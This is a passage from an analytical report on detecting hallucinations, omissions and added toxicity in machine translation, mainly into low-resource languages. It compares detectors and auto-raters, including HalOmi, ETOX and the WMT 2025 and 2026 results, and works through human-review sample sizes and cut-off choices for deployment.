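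The two tests are too different for this result to contradict HalOmi, where log-probability did well in low-resource languages. The Sinhala errors were made by editing English text, not by a system translating Sinhala. In HalOmi, the better method depended on whether the hallucinations were natural. Source contribution beat log-probability by 0.83 to 0.72 on hallucinations induced by weakening the NLLB model's connection to the source, but log-probability led by 0.79 to 0.74 on natural ones. An earlier detector trained on planted errors was also among the worst on the natural German–English hallucinations, and most of the translations it flagged were correct.

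In the Sinhala study, the detector's AUROC drops to about 0.5 when it receives the wrong Sinhala source or none, so it uses the source. But a version trained without any Sinhala still reaches 0.85. The damaged English evidently contains clues, such as odd word choices, that a fluent natural hallucination might lack.

The researchers then ran the detector on 1,485 translations from each of eight systems. The number flagged ranged from 51 for the smaller NLLB model to 433 for OPUS-MT. Nobody checked these flags by hand. The detector had also flagged 4.5% of the undamaged human translations. At that rate it would flag about 67 of 1,485 good translations, so all 51 NLLB flags could be false alarms. False alarms are less likely to explain all 433 OPUS-MT flags.

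Some false alarms come from differences between the languages. The detector may mark a pronoun as invented when English needs it but the spoken Sinhala left it out. It also tends to flag synonyms, because "stated" was labelled as an error in the training data where the reference had "said".

### Omissions

In the earlier example, where the translation drops the instruction to boil the water, the model may have been confident in every word it wrote, and every word depends on the source. On HalOmi's omissions, average log-probability scored 0.56 and source contribution 0.48, which is about chance. The Sinhala detector can't mark omissions because it labels only words in the translation.

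The solution is to reverse the measure and calculate how much each source word contributed to the output. In the example, "boil" should have contributed little. The reversed measure, which Dale and colleagues call ALTIᵀ, had the highest average score for omissions, 0.77. It clearly flagged a Spanish translation that kept a sentence about the discovery of a tomb in 1922 but dropped the next one, which said that the tomb had been left virtually undisturbed.

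Optimal transport scored 0.70 on omissions but was nearly useless for detecting hallucinations in the same data. XNLI, LaBSE and BLASER also detected omissions well in high-resource languages but did worse than the internal methods in low-resource ones, so BLASER's advantage in low-resource languages doesn't extend to omissions.

These scores provide little information about the most dangerous omissions. HalOmi grades severity by the number of missing words, so a missing "not" falls in the same mildest category as a missing "just". A length check can detect that half a paragraph is missing if the developer knows the normal length ratio for the language pair, but it can't detect a missing "not" because the translation's length is still normal.

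### Toxic words that the source didn't contain

Software can look for added toxicity, one kind of invented content, by using word lists. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which introduced the NLLB models, supplied lists of toxic words in 200 languages. Translators compiled them from categories such as profanities, common insults and hate speech. A translation has added toxicity under this method if it contains a listed word and the source contains none. The method later became known as ETOX.

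Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, applied the lists to translations of 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages. The English sentences, such as "I am a disabled parent", combined templates with nearly 600 descriptions of people, and none contained a listed word. An NLLB model added toxicity to between 0% and 5% of them, depending on the language. The rate was below 1% in all but 13 languages, and above 2% in six: Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin. Four of the six are low-resource by the study's definition. The team removed languages with higher rates because it considered their lists faulty, so the 5% maximum is partly artificial.

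Native speakers then checked every flagged sentence in several languages.

| Translation into | Sentences flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1,827 | 0% |
| French | 898 | 0.1% |
| Basque | 4,802 | 0.9% |
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 5.9% |
| Persian | 1,192 | 35.8% |
| Chinese (simplified) | 49 | 59.2% |

Most false alarms are words that are offensive only in some contexts. The results for Basque and Kinyarwanda show that a list can be accurate in a language with relatively little data. But the templates were chosen to provoke errors. On the ordinary FLORES sentences, the checkers confirmed four toxic words in Kinyarwanda, one in Chinese and none in the other languages they examined.

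It is harder to tell how much toxicity the lists miss. The checkers also read up to 280 unflagged sentences per language and found toxicity in at most 2.9% of them. The share of toxic sentences that the list missed could be higher. In French, where the checkers found the 2.9%, the list had flagged only 0.2% of all translations, so it could have missed more toxic sentences than it found. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the checkers' sample came from the riskiest sentences. The checkers were also told to count only other forms of words already on the list, so an insult made of ordinary words, such as "filthy pig", could pass unnoticed.

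The team also left out 27 languages, including Bhojpuri, Nepali, Sinhala and Tamil, because its software couldn't reliably separate their words. This gap matters most for Tamil, where M2M-100's hallucinations often contained toxic words.

Hallucination detectors can't replace the lists. Nearly half of the toxic words (45.6%) had a high source contribution, which suggests they were mistranslations rather than hallucinations. For example, the model translated "gangly" into Catalan as a word meaning "bastard". Costa-jussà and colleagues tried flagging words with a low source contribution and an unstable translation, but this caught only 22% of the toxic translations while flagging 11% of all translations.

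A trained classifier can work where word lists don't, because it doesn't need to match words. OmniTOX, from Alastruey and colleagues, applies a small classifier to sentence representations that cover 1,600 languages. In tests on 30 languages, its AUROC averaged 0.86, with a low of 0.66, while its predecessor, MuTox, averaged 0.80. A version trained only on English and Spanish averaged 0.82, which is encouraging for languages without labelled examples, but nobody has tested OmniTOX in the other 1,570 or so languages.

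### When the translation system is closed

Many people use commercial systems that don't give users access to attention weights or source contributions, and often don't give access to probabilities. The internal methods, including the best one for omissions, can't be used on these systems in their usual form.

One workaround is to feed the source and the finished translation to an open model and record the probability it assigns to each word of the translation. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke did this with an NLLB model to get the log-probability score of 0.88 on their artificial errors. The method should work best when the open model handles the language well. If it doesn't, it may assign a low probability to a correct translation, and it may penalise a better system for using words the open model would not have produced.

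External tools are the more obvious choice where they cover the language. Repetition checks, string comparisons and toxicity lists work on text from any system. A user can also request several translations and compare them, if the service doesn't return the same one each time. In the German–English study, disagreement between alternative translations was a fairly good sign of hallucination, although the researchers produced the alternatives by altering the model.

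Even with access to probabilities, it might still be hard to detect these errors in newer systems. The internal methods described here worked well on conventional translation models, but a language model that reasons before answering may draft a translation and then copy it into its answer. Every word of the copy could then be highly probable, even if the draft was wrong.

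## Can current auto-raters pick out catastrophic translations?

Some auto-raters can pick out catastrophic translations in some languages. At WMT 2025, the best auto-raters caught many of the Bhojpuri and Serbian translations that had failed as a whole, but a second human annotator did better. No auto-rater came first in both languages, and in Egyptian Arabic about two in five auto-raters did no better than flagging every translation. The test didn't include Maasai. In 2026, two teams used language models to judge translations into languages such as Northern Sámi and Ligurian, but had no human scores in those languages to check the results against.

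### The WMT 2025 test

Lavie and colleagues counted a translation as catastrophic if the first of its two annotators scored it below 10. They compared 45 auto-raters on translations from English into six languages, using the cut-off that gave each auto-rater its highest F1. They also evaluated the second annotator as one more auto-rater. The table shows some of the F1 scores, in percent.

| Auto-rater | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Icelandic | Estonian | Russian | Egyptian Arabic |
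|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 78 | 86 | 46 | 24 | 13 | 98 |
| Claude 4 | 61 | 73 | 49 | 19 | 16 | 77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39 | 74 | 54 | 23 | 15 | 84 |
| Polyic-3 | 67 | 33 | 48 | 15 | 12 | 81 |
| CometKiwi | 58 | 55 | 41 | 14 | 13 | 84 |
| TASER, with reference | 50 | 56 | 53 | 21 | 16 | 77 |
| TASER, without reference | 36 | 23 | 45 | 9 | 12 | 76 |
| GEMBA-v2 | 25 | 29 | 47 | 13 | 14 | 76 |
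| chrF | 36 | 17 | 41 | 17 | 9 | 80 |
| Source-only model | 18 | 8 | 26 | 14 | 13 | 76 |
| Lowest of all 45 | 18 | 7 | 26 | 8 | 9 | 76 |

Polyic-3 is related to COMET but uses more information than the one translation it is scoring. TASER prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and GEMBA-v2 prompts the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. The source-only model isn't given the translation. The organisers included it to expose tests that an auto-rater can do well on for the wrong reasons.

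All these scores are upper limits, because the organisers chose each cut-off using the same translations they tested it on.

### Why 84% can be a worse result than 74%

The source-only model gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so it can't tell a good translation from a broken one. Yet it scored 76% in Arabic. The earlier formula for flagging everything, 2*b* ÷ (1 + *b*), gives an F1 of 76% when the base rate is

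*b* = F1 ÷ (2 − F1) = 0.76 ÷ 1.24 ≈ 0.61

About 61% of the Arabic translations were probably catastrophic. This share is inferred from the table, but the rest of the column supports it. If the cut-off can be chosen freely, any auto-rater can flag every translation, so it should never score lower than it would by doing so. In Arabic, 19 of the 45 auto-raters scored exactly 76%, the score expected from flagging everything, and none scored lower.

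By the same reasoning, the lowest score in each column implies that at most about 10% of the Bhojpuri translations were catastrophic, 4% of the Serbian, 4% of the Estonian, 15% of the Icelandic and 5% of the Russian.

GPT-4.1's F1 score of 74% in Serbian is therefore much more impressive than its 84% in Arabic. The counts below are invented to match these scores and the estimated base rates.

| Of 1,000 translations | Arabic | Serbian |
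|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 613 | 36 |
| Caught | 582 | 27 |
| False alarms | 194 | 10 |
| Share of acceptable translations flagged | 50% | 1% |
| F1 | 84% | 74% |

A reviewer could work with the Serbian detector. The Arabic one flags half of the acceptable translations.

### Choosing an auto-rater for a new language

Polyic-3 had the best score in Bhojpuri (67%) but only 33% in Serbian, while GPT-4.1 had the best score in Serbian but only 39% in Bhojpuri. Claude 4 was the most consistent, with 61% in Bhojpuri and 73% in Serbian, and had the highest average of the 45 auto-raters. A developer working on a seventh language couldn't tell from these results which auto-rater to use. The top score in each column also slightly overstates how well auto-raters perform, because the best of 45 will usually have had some luck.

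Some of the better results depend on a human reference translation, which nobody has when screening new output. Without the reference, TASER's score fell from 56% to 23% in Serbian and from 50% to 36% in Bhojpuri. One plausible reason is that the reference shows the model which script and variety the translation should be in.

The main WMT ranking doesn't help much either. It measures how often an auto-rater puts two translations of the same source in the same order as the annotator did, counting ties. Over the 14 language pairs with references, chrF agreed with the annotators on 55% of pairs of translations and Claude 4 on only 35%. But at finding failed Serbian translations, Claude 4 scored 73% and chrF 17%. Perhaps Claude is bad at choosing between two decent translations but good at noticing a failed one.

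GEMBA-v2 shows the opposite pattern. Lavie and colleagues ranked auto-raters separately on English to Italian and English to Maasai, the two pairs without references, and GEMBA-v2 came joint first with an overall score of 0.638, ahead of GPT-4.1 (0.611) and CometKiwi (0.501). Yet it was among the weaker detectors of catastrophic translations in Bhojpuri and Serbian, and in Arabic it did no better than flagging every translation.

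In that ranking, a model that reads only the translation scored 0.542, better than CometKiwi. On individual segments, it agreed with the annotators on 49% of pairs, compared with 53% for the best auto-rater. So most of what the auto-raters achieved on segments was possible without checking the translation against the source. A model that doesn't see the source can't detect a fluent hallucination, such as a fluent sentence about the wrong subject. The published averages combine Maasai with Italian, so it is unclear in which language this matters more.

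### Did machines beat people in Icelandic and Russian?

In Icelandic, GPT-4.1 scored 54% and the second annotator 46%. In Russian, Claude 4 and TASER scored 16% and the second annotator 13%. These results reflect the labels more than the auto-raters, because a translation counts as catastrophic if one particular annotator scored it below 10, and people often disagree about translations that are bad but partly usable. One annotator may give such a translation 8 and another 25.

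In Russian, the annotators disagreed so much that the source-only model also scored 13%. The second annotator's score predicted the first annotator's verdict no better than the apparent difficulty of the source did. The Icelandic result is more meaningful, since 54% is well above the source-only model's 26%, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 judges Icelandic better than a person does. Testing that would require several annotators per translation and a label based on their agreement.

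Annotators agreed much more in Arabic, Bhojpuri and Serbian, where the output was often in the wrong language, dialect or script. These are also the languages in which every auto-rater did worse than the second annotator. Lavie and colleagues attribute part of this weakness to training on human scores, from which auto-raters tend to learn what scores are typical for a language. Such auto-raters are therefore likely to score translations into low-resource languages lower and less consistently.

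### Would a language check have caught these failures?

The systems that wrote in the wrong variety or script reached the human evaluation because the automatic metrics used for selection flagged no major problem. A language classifier such as GlotLID is an obvious extra check, and WMT (2026) suggests language identification as a possible method for a new task. The 2025 comparison didn't include such a classifier, so we don't know how many of the failures it would have caught. The three languages would probably pose very different problems for it.

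Counting Cyrillic and Latin letters may not be enough to detect the Serbian failures, even though they look like the easiest to catch. chrF compares a translation with the reference character by character, so it should give Latin text almost no credit against a Cyrillic reference and find these failures easily, but it scored 17%. Perhaps the annotators accepted much of the Latin output, or many of the Serbian failures had another cause. In the first case, a script check would also flag many translations that the annotators considered fine.

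Some of the Bhojpuri output mixed languages. A classifier that gives one label to a 100-word passage could label it Bhojpuri and miss the sentences in another language. Checking each sentence separately would help, but the classifier would have less text to work with, and Bhojpuri shares many words with neighbouring languages.

Egyptian and Standard Arabic use the same alphabet and much of the same vocabulary, and some sentences are acceptable in both. Classifiers are known to confuse close varieties, as when one mistook the Indonesian translations for Malay. But even a mediocre classifier would have been useful on this data because the failures were common. Suppose it recognises 80% of the Standard Arabic and wrongly flags 20% of the Egyptian, and that all the catastrophic translations were in Standard Arabic. At a base rate of 61%, its precision would be 86% and its F1 83%, about the same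 as the best auto-raters. If a better translation system made this mistake only 2% of the time, the same classifier's precision would drop to 8%.

A language check can't detect a hallucination in the right language, so it has to work alongside an auto-rater that compares the translation with the source.

### Marking errors in Maasai

In another WMT 2025 task, auto-raters marked the errors in each translation and rated them minor or major. Lavie and colleagues compared these marks character by character with the first annotator's, and gave half credit for an error marked with the wrong severity. The table shows the F1 scores of the second annotator and of the best main entry or baseline.

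| English into | Second annotator | Best auto-rater |
|---|---|---|
| Maasai | 93% | 35% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78% | 21% |
| Serbian | 60% | 23% |
| Bhojpuri | 57% | 9% |
| Italian | 31% | 12% |
| Chinese | 12% | 9% |

Two annotators' marks match perfectly when both mark a whole segment as an error, but they often choose different words when each marks only a few in a mostly good translation. The 93% therefore doesn't mean that the Maasai annotators were more careful than the Chinese ones.

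Most auto-raters are built to find short errors. The best system for Maasai was GemSpanEval, a language model that Google trained on earlier MQM annotations. Another entry, AIP, prompted o3 to mark only the smallest piece of text responsible for each error. If a 100-word passage is entirely invented, marking three words is technically correct but misleading, because a reviewer would assume the other 97 are fine.

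The scores also depend on how they are averaged. The 35% comes from pooling the characters of all segments. When Lavie and colleagues averaged over segments instead, xCOMET had the best Maasai score, at 49%, and GemSpanEval fell to 31%. The second annotator scored 96%, so the gap between the human and the auto-raters remains large.

The published precision and recall figures for this task seem to be swapped. For Arabic, AIP's precision is listed as 2.5% and its recall as 30%, which would mean it marked 12 times as much text as the annotator. That is impossible if the annotator marked whole segments in much of the data. Swapping the columns would also fit AIP's instruction to mark as little as possible. The swap would not change the F1 scores.

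### Challenge sets

WMT also invites researchers to submit examples designed to fool auto-raters. CoDrift, one of the 2025 sets, has 3,326 translations that begin faithfully and then continue with fluent but irrelevant text. For example, a correct translation of "The clinic opens at eight" might be followed by a paragraph about the clinic's history. The researchers used language models to write the extra text and varied its length and how closely it related to the source. CometKiwi, MetricX and another metric, ReMedy, often gave these translations high scores. Comparing the lengths of the source and the translation would catch the longer additions, so such checks are worth keeping even when a trained metric is available.

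A smaller set, MSLC25, tested auto-raters on empty translations and text in mixed or wrong languages. Some gave unexpected scores to empty text. A program can detect an empty translation with certainty, so this check doesn't need a neural network.

The most direct evidence on low-resource languages comes from the SSA-MTE set, which has nearly 12,800 human scores for translations in 11 language pairs, most involving an African language and English. Most auto-raters had Spearman correlations below 0.4 with the human scores. For Portuguese to Emakhuwa, the correlations fell to around 0.1. MetricX-25, a trained metric built on a 12-billion-parameter language model, did about as well as the simpler chrF. These correlations don't measure how many catastrophic translations the auto-raters missed, but an auto-rater with a correlation of 0.1 could flag them well only if its errors followed an unusual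 pattern.

### Language models as judges in 2026

The 2026 evaluation task covers 21 language pairs (WMT, 2026). It adds translation from English into Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi but drops Bhojpuri, Maasai and Serbian. It keeps only Egyptian Arabic from the three languages in which auto-raters fell furthest short of people, so the 2026 results can't show whether newer auto-raters have caught up in the other two.

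The organisers also changed how they choose translations for human scoring. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would evaluate every system, with no automatic metric removing some first. This prevents a metric's blind spots from affecting which systems people see. However, annotators see fewer translations from the weaker systems as the evaluation goes on. This saves effort when the aim is to find the best system, but probably leaves fewer catastrophic translations for testing detectors.

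The organisers titled their 2026 findings "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*. This is encouraging for people who need an evaluator they can run on their own computers. But an evaluator can be competitive across 21 language pairs and still fail in the three smallest languages.

Two of the 2026 entries show how hard it is to build a judge for a language without human scores. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, prompted GPT-5.4 to score translations and developed their prompts on Chinese and German data. For Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks, they took 2,000 translated segments, assumed these were correct, and damaged half with random punctuation errors, missing or added words, and pieces of the English source. Several commercial models seemed to detect the damage better than NorMistral-11B,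 an open model trained on the languages of Norway, but the prompt had been written for the commercial models. A random extra word is also much easier to notice than a fluent hallucination.

Garland and Berger couldn't tell whether newer models are better judges of low-resource languages, so they submitted two versions. One used GPT-5.4 throughout, and the other switched to the newer GPT-5.6 Terra for Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi. When two prompts ranked translations about equally well, they preferred the one whose results changed least when the cut-off moved. This stability is more useful in a new language than a slightly better result at the best cut-off, because any cut-off there is partly a guess.

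In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) prompted GPT-4.1 mini three times for each translation, once to compare the translation with the source, once to look for bad grammar and style in the translation alone, and once to check that names and terms stayed the same throughout the document. They then ranked the translation systems by average score.

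Some of the rankings look odd. In Ladin, the open model GPT OSS 120B came first, although its average rank over all language pairs was 18.4. In Ligurian, translations people wrote from scratch came 20th. Either the human translations were poor or the judge is too weak in Ligurian to identify good ones. The judge put machine translations corrected by people first or second in every pair that had them, so its rankings aren't simply random. It also ranked human translations only 15th in Czech to German, so part of the problem may be a general bias towards more literal translations. Kim and colleagues had no human scores when they wrote the paper and left the question open.

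Comparing judges can at least show where they are unreliable, as the 20-point gap in Tencent's test of Hy-MT3 did for languages such as Tibetan and Uyghur. But judges that agree can still be wrong, because models trained on similar web text can make the same mistakes.

### Finding error-free translations instead

The 2026 edition adds a task in which auto-raters look for error-free translations instead of bad ones. A translation counts as error-free if the annotator scored it at least 85 and marked no errors, which include failures to follow an instruction about the translation. The auto-raters are not allowed to use a reference, and the main measure is the Matthews correlation. Screening this way is safer for a clinic because it withholds a translation unless there is evidence that it is good.

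It could also catch a single dangerous word that barely lowers the overall score. Under the WMT (2026) scoring rules, each major error takes 10 points off a score of 100 and each minor one takes off 2.5, while a major error covering the whole segment gives a score of 0. A medicine leaflet whose only major error is that "must not" has become "may" would therefore score 90 if the rest were perfect. That is too high to trigger a low-score alarm, but the marked error alone would keep the translation from counting as error-free. Auto-raters can also report missing content, which they couldn't do by marking words in the translation.

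The weakness of the Matthews correlation is that it counts all errors the same, however severe they are. Suppose two auto-raters each approve 500 of the same 1,000 translations, 20 of them wrongly. They get the same Matthews correlation even if one wrongly approved 20 translations with missing commas and the other approved 20 hallucinations. To tell them apart, the organisers would have to report how many approved translations people had scored close to 0.

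## How should a system be checked before it is deployed?

To decide whether to release a language, developers should have people who read it check a random sample of translations. If a sample of 300 contains no catastrophic error, the error rate is probably below 1%. After release, automatic detectors can help developers decide whether to show each translation, but when errors are rare, most alarms are false, and the detectors still miss some of the worst errors. In the United States, a qualified human translator must review machine translations of critical health texts, whatever a detector's score.

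### How many translations should people read?

If a share *p* of all translations are catastrophic, the chance that *n* random ones include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1% and 300 translations, that chance is about 5%. So if the sample contains no errors, we can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. In general, the upper limit is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

To show that the rate is below 0.1%, people would have to read about 3,000 translations without finding an error. If they do find errors, they need larger samples to support the same claim:

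| Catastrophic errors found | Sample needed to show a rate below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 770 | 7,800 |

A good system can fail the smallest test by bad luck, so a larger sample is sometimes better. A system with a true error rate of 0.2% has only a 55% chance of getting through 300 translations without an error. If the developer reads 770 translations and allows up to three errors, the system's chance of passing rises to 93%. The developer has to choose the sample size and the permitted number of errors in advance, because adding translations until the system passes invalidates the 95% guarantee.

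Rejecting a bad system takes much less work than approving a good one. If one in five translations is catastrophic, the chance of seeing none in a random sample of 20 is about 1%, so a competent reader can rule out such a system in less than an hour.

The annotation needed to approve a system is also manageable. Kocmi and colleagues measured 34 seconds per segment for error span annotation, so 300 segments take less than three hours and 3,000 take about 28 hours. The larger sample may still be difficult to annotate in a language with very few available readers.

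Readers also overlook errors. If they notice only a share *r* of the catastrophic ones, the upper limit on the catastrophic error rate rises to about 3 ÷ (*n* × *r*), where *n* is the number of translations checked. For example, if a reader who notices half of the catastrophic errors finds none in 300 translations, the rate could still be as high as about 2%.

Whether a catastrophic error rate of 1% per sentence is low enough depends on the length of the text. If errors are independent, a 20-sentence leaflet has an 18% chance of containing at least one such error at that rate, and a 2% chance at a rate of 0.1%. A hospital's limit should therefore apply to whole documents.

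### Which translations should they read?

A test sample shows how well the system handles the kind of text it was drawn from. Suppose 95% of a service's messages are casual chat, 4% are official notices and 1% are about health. A random sample of 300 would contain about three health messages. The system could mistranslate every health message and still have an overall error rate of about 1%. The developer should therefore draw a separate sample of at least 300 messages from each kind of text where errors could do serious harm. The developer should also sample each direction of translation separately, because translation into a low-resource language is usually worse than translation out of it.

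Sentences from the same document provide less information than sentences from different ones, because they share a topic and often the same errors. If each document contributes *m* sentences, and errors within a document have a correlation of *ρ*, the sample is worth only

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent sentences. With 30 sentences from each of ten documents and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 sentences are worth about 77, and finding no errors shows only that the rate is below about 4%. One sentence from each of 300 documents would be much better, as long as the readers can see enough context.

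Readers should answer two questions about each translation: could it seriously mislead someone, and is it unusable? A single score would not distinguish the missing "not" in a medicine leaflet from the harmless Serbian sentence in the wrong alphabet. It also helps to test the system on sentences chosen to be difficult, containing doses, dates, negations and names. These can reveal faults that a random sample misses, but they can't be used to estimate the overall error rate.

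A developer releasing a system for many languages should expect some to pass the 300-sentence test by chance. If 100 languages each had a true error rate of 1%, about five would pass. The developer therefore needs to monitor translations after release, even in languages that passed.

### What buyers and developers require

St James's Hospital in Dublin asked for quotations for translation software in July 2026. Its essential requirements were ease of use, translation quality in a medical context and compliance with European data protection law (Mc Donagh, 2026, *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*). These requirements are sensible, but no one can test "quality in a medical context" until the hospital sets a maximum error rate for each language.

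Another approach is to start with a few languages. Monash Health, an Australian hospital network where 45% of patients speak a language other than English at home, is testing a real-time translation tool that will initially cover 10 commonly spoken languages (Lagonsin, 2026, *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*). Limiting the languages makes it easier to find people to check the output, but speakers of rarer languages have to wait, and we won't learn from the trial how well the tool would serve them.

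Meta reported non-trivial quality when translating into about 1,200 languages, which is a much lower bar. That standard is useful for research, but a translation can meet it and still contain a wrong dose. Developers could release languages that meet only this standard for limited purposes, such as helping an English speaker get the gist of a web page, but not for medical instructions.

### Choosing a cut-off for single translations

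Suppose a service translates 100,000 messages, and a detector catches 80% of the catastrophic translations but also flags 5% of the others.

| | 2% catastrophic | 0.1% catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic translations | 2,000 | 100 |
| Caught | 1,600 | 80 |
| Missed | 400 | 20 |
| False alarms | 4,900 | 4,995 |
| Precision | 25% | 1.6% |

If a reviewer needs two minutes per flagged message, finding one catastrophic translation takes about eight minutes in the first case and about two hours in the second.

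The developer can change this balance by moving the cut-off. In the next table, the hypothetical detector flags every translation that scores below the cut-off, and 2% of the 100,000 translations are catastrophic.

| Cut-off | Recall | Acceptable translations flagged | Total flagged | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 1% | 2,180 | 800 |
| Medium | 80% | 5% | 6,500 | 400 |
| High | 90% | 15% | 16,500 | 200 |

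*ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes three ways to choose a cut-off for flagging translations. One way is for an organisation with a fixed budget to flag as many translations as it can review and work out how many errors will remain. With time for 7,000 reviews, it would choose the medium cut-off and leave 400 errors, or 0.4 per 100 messages. Another is to set a risk target and work out how many translations need review to meet it. An organisation that accepts at most 0.2 errors per 100 messages needs the high cut-off and has to review 16.5% of the messages.

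Both calculations assume that reviewers correct every error they see. If they overlook one in ten, another 160 errors get through at the medium cut-off.

The third method puts a cost on each kind of mistake. If a missed error costs *k* times as much as a false alarm, the total cost is

false alarms + *k* × missed errors

In the example, the low cut-off is best when *k* is 5, the medium one when *k* is 20 and the high one when *k* is 100. But if only 0.1% of translations were catastrophic, the low cut-off would be the best of the three even with *k* at 100. A cut-off that suits a weak translation system can therefore be wrong for a better one, even if each error does the same harm.

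On the detector's ROC curve, the best point is where a line with this slope touches the curve from above:

slope = (acceptable translations ÷ bad translations) ÷ *k*

In Garland and Berger's example, one in six segments contains an error and *k* is 10, so the slope is 5 ÷ 10, or ½. Raising the cut-off is worthwhile as long as each extra percentage point of false alarms adds at least half a point of recall. They acknowledge this is approximate because some missed errors do far more harm than others. A clinic could use a separate, higher cut-off for messages about medicines.

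### Testing the detector on the right text

These calculations need reliable figures for recall and false alarms. Garland and Berger advise measuring them on a sample of translations from the same system, with the same language pair, subject and type of text as the real work. They suggest at least about 50 segments with errors and 50 without. If 2% of translations are catastrophic, a random sample needs about 2,500 segments to include 50 catastrophic ones. At 0.1%, it needs 50,000. Even with 50 catastrophic segments, a measured recall of 80% is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way.

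Checking flagged and unflagged translations separately requires less reading. Suppose the detector flags 6,500 of 100,000 messages, and people read 500 flagged and 500 unflagged ones. They find 123 catastrophic translations in the first group and two in the second. Across all 100,000 messages, that implies about 1,600 caught errors and 370 missed ones. The first estimate is fairly precise, but because the
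second rests on only two errors, the true number missed could easily be anywhere between 50 and 1,300. Most of the remaining effort should therefore go into reading unflagged messages, although review teams normally concentrate on flagged ones.

The test also has to be repeated when the translation system changes. Garland and Berger tested detectors on the output of three systems each for Chinese to English and English to German, using data from 2023. Detectors generally did worse on better translation systems, probably because those systems make subtler errors. For Chinese, the area under the ROC curve for MetricX fell from 0.81 on the weakest system to 0.72 on the strongest. For German, the prompt-based detector GEMBA fell from 0.83 to 0.69.

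The main analysis in one study of error detectors counted a translation as "bad" if it contained any error, even in punctuation, and 68% of one system's Chinese-to-English translations met that definition. The analysis therefore doesn't show how well the detectors would find catastrophic translations. A developer can still use the study's methods for choosing a cut-off, but has to repeat the measurements with the errors that matter.

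### Cheap checks first

It makes sense to start with the checks that need the least computation and run them on every message. A simple program can look for empty output, the wrong script, repeated phrases, copied source text and abnormal length. A language classifier and a list of toxic words need little more computation. A similarity tool or quality estimation model can follow, then a large language model, and finally a person.

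Suppose a large language model costs 1 cent per check and a person costs $1. Checking all 100,000 messages with the language model would cost $1,000. If cheaper checks first narrowed the number to 10,000, the language model would cost $100. If it then sent 2,000 of those to people, their work would cost $2,000. But neither the language model nor a person would check the other 90,000 messages for errors. The cheaper checks should exempt messages only if tests have shown that the messages they pass contain few catastrophic errors.

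Flagging a translation when either of two detectors raises an alarm catches more errors, while requiring both to raise one reduces false alarms. This table uses two detectors like the one above, at an error rate of 2%, and assumes that their mistakes are independent.

| | One detector | Flag if either does | Flag only if both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 96% | 64% |
| Errors missed | 400 | 80 | 720 |
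| False alarms | 4,900 | 9,555 | 245 |

Detectors' mistakes are rarely independent. Suppose both detectors miss the same 200 of the 2,000 errors, perhaps because neither model has learned the words involved. Each also misses another 200 of the remaining 1,800. If these other misses are independent, about 22 of them overlap, so the two detectors together miss about 222 errors, instead of the 80 they would miss if all their mistakes were independent. A third detector with the same blind spot would not catch any of the first 200.

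This problem is likely to be worse in low-resource languages, because many detectors have learned from the same small amount of text. Asking one model several times and taking the majority answer can correct occasional errors, but not errors the model makes every time. When Chopra and colleagues took a majority vote of three answers from each model, GPT-OSS-120B reached a Matthews correlation of 0.52 on the planted errors of 2022, up from 0.35 for its best single-answer result. Llama 3.3 scored 0.61 with the vote and 0.62 without it.

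It is better to combine checks that use different information. A language classifier can flag fluent Russian that a quality estimation model has scored as good Kazakh, and a length check can flag a missing paragraph even if neither model works well for the language.

An organisation that shows only the safest translations might need a different detector from one that removes only the worst. On one set of Chinese-to-English translations, Garland and Berger found that CometKiwi was better at picking out translations with errors, while prismSrc, which was weaker overall, was better at picking out error-free ones. They suggest using each detector for the task it does better, but they didn't test a combined system.

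### Back-translation

Someone who reads only English can have the output translated back into English and compare it with the original. This check is easy to understand and needs no special tool, but it tests two translations at once. If "Do not take this with alcohol" comes back as "Take this with alcohol", the error could be in either one.

Translating the output back into the source language can introduce a new error. If the system translates poorly from Sinhala, it may turn a correct Sinhala sentence into nonsense, and the user then rejects a good translation.

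The return translation can also hide an error, which is more dangerous. If the first translation leaves an English word unchanged, the word will probably still be there in the return translation. If the system has learned the wrong meaning for a Sinhala word, it may make the same mistake in both directions and end up with the original English word. A model that writes fluent English can also turn a garbled sentence into a sensible one by filling in the likely meaning.

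Output in the wrong language is especially easy to miss. If a user asks for Bhojpuri and gets Hindi, a multilingual system can translate the Hindi back into perfect English, so the back-translation won't reveal the mistake.

All of this gets worse when both directions are weak. In this invented example, the system translates 10,000 sentences and translates them back.

| | Strong language pair | Weak language pair |
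|---|---|---|
| Bad translations | 200 | 2,000 |
| Bad translations that look fine after back-translation | 40 | 800 |
| Good translations that look bad after back-translation | 196 | 1,600 |
| Share of reassuring results that are wrong | 0.4% | 11% |

The table is based on the assumption that translating back into the source language hides 20% of the errors in the strong pair and 40% in the weak one, and makes good translations look wrong 2% of the time in the strong pair and 20% in the weak one. In both pairs, slightly less than half of the flagged translations are actually bad. The pairs differ mainly in the translations that aren't flagged, one in nine of which is bad in the weak pair.

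### Experiments with people who read only one language

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru et al., 2023) describes a study in which physicians decided whether to show patients machine-translated discharge instructions from an emergency department. Quality estimation helped them rely on the translations more appropriately. Back-translation helped them detect more clinically harmful errors, which quality estimation often missed. This supports showing users both, at least in languages that the system translates well in both directions.

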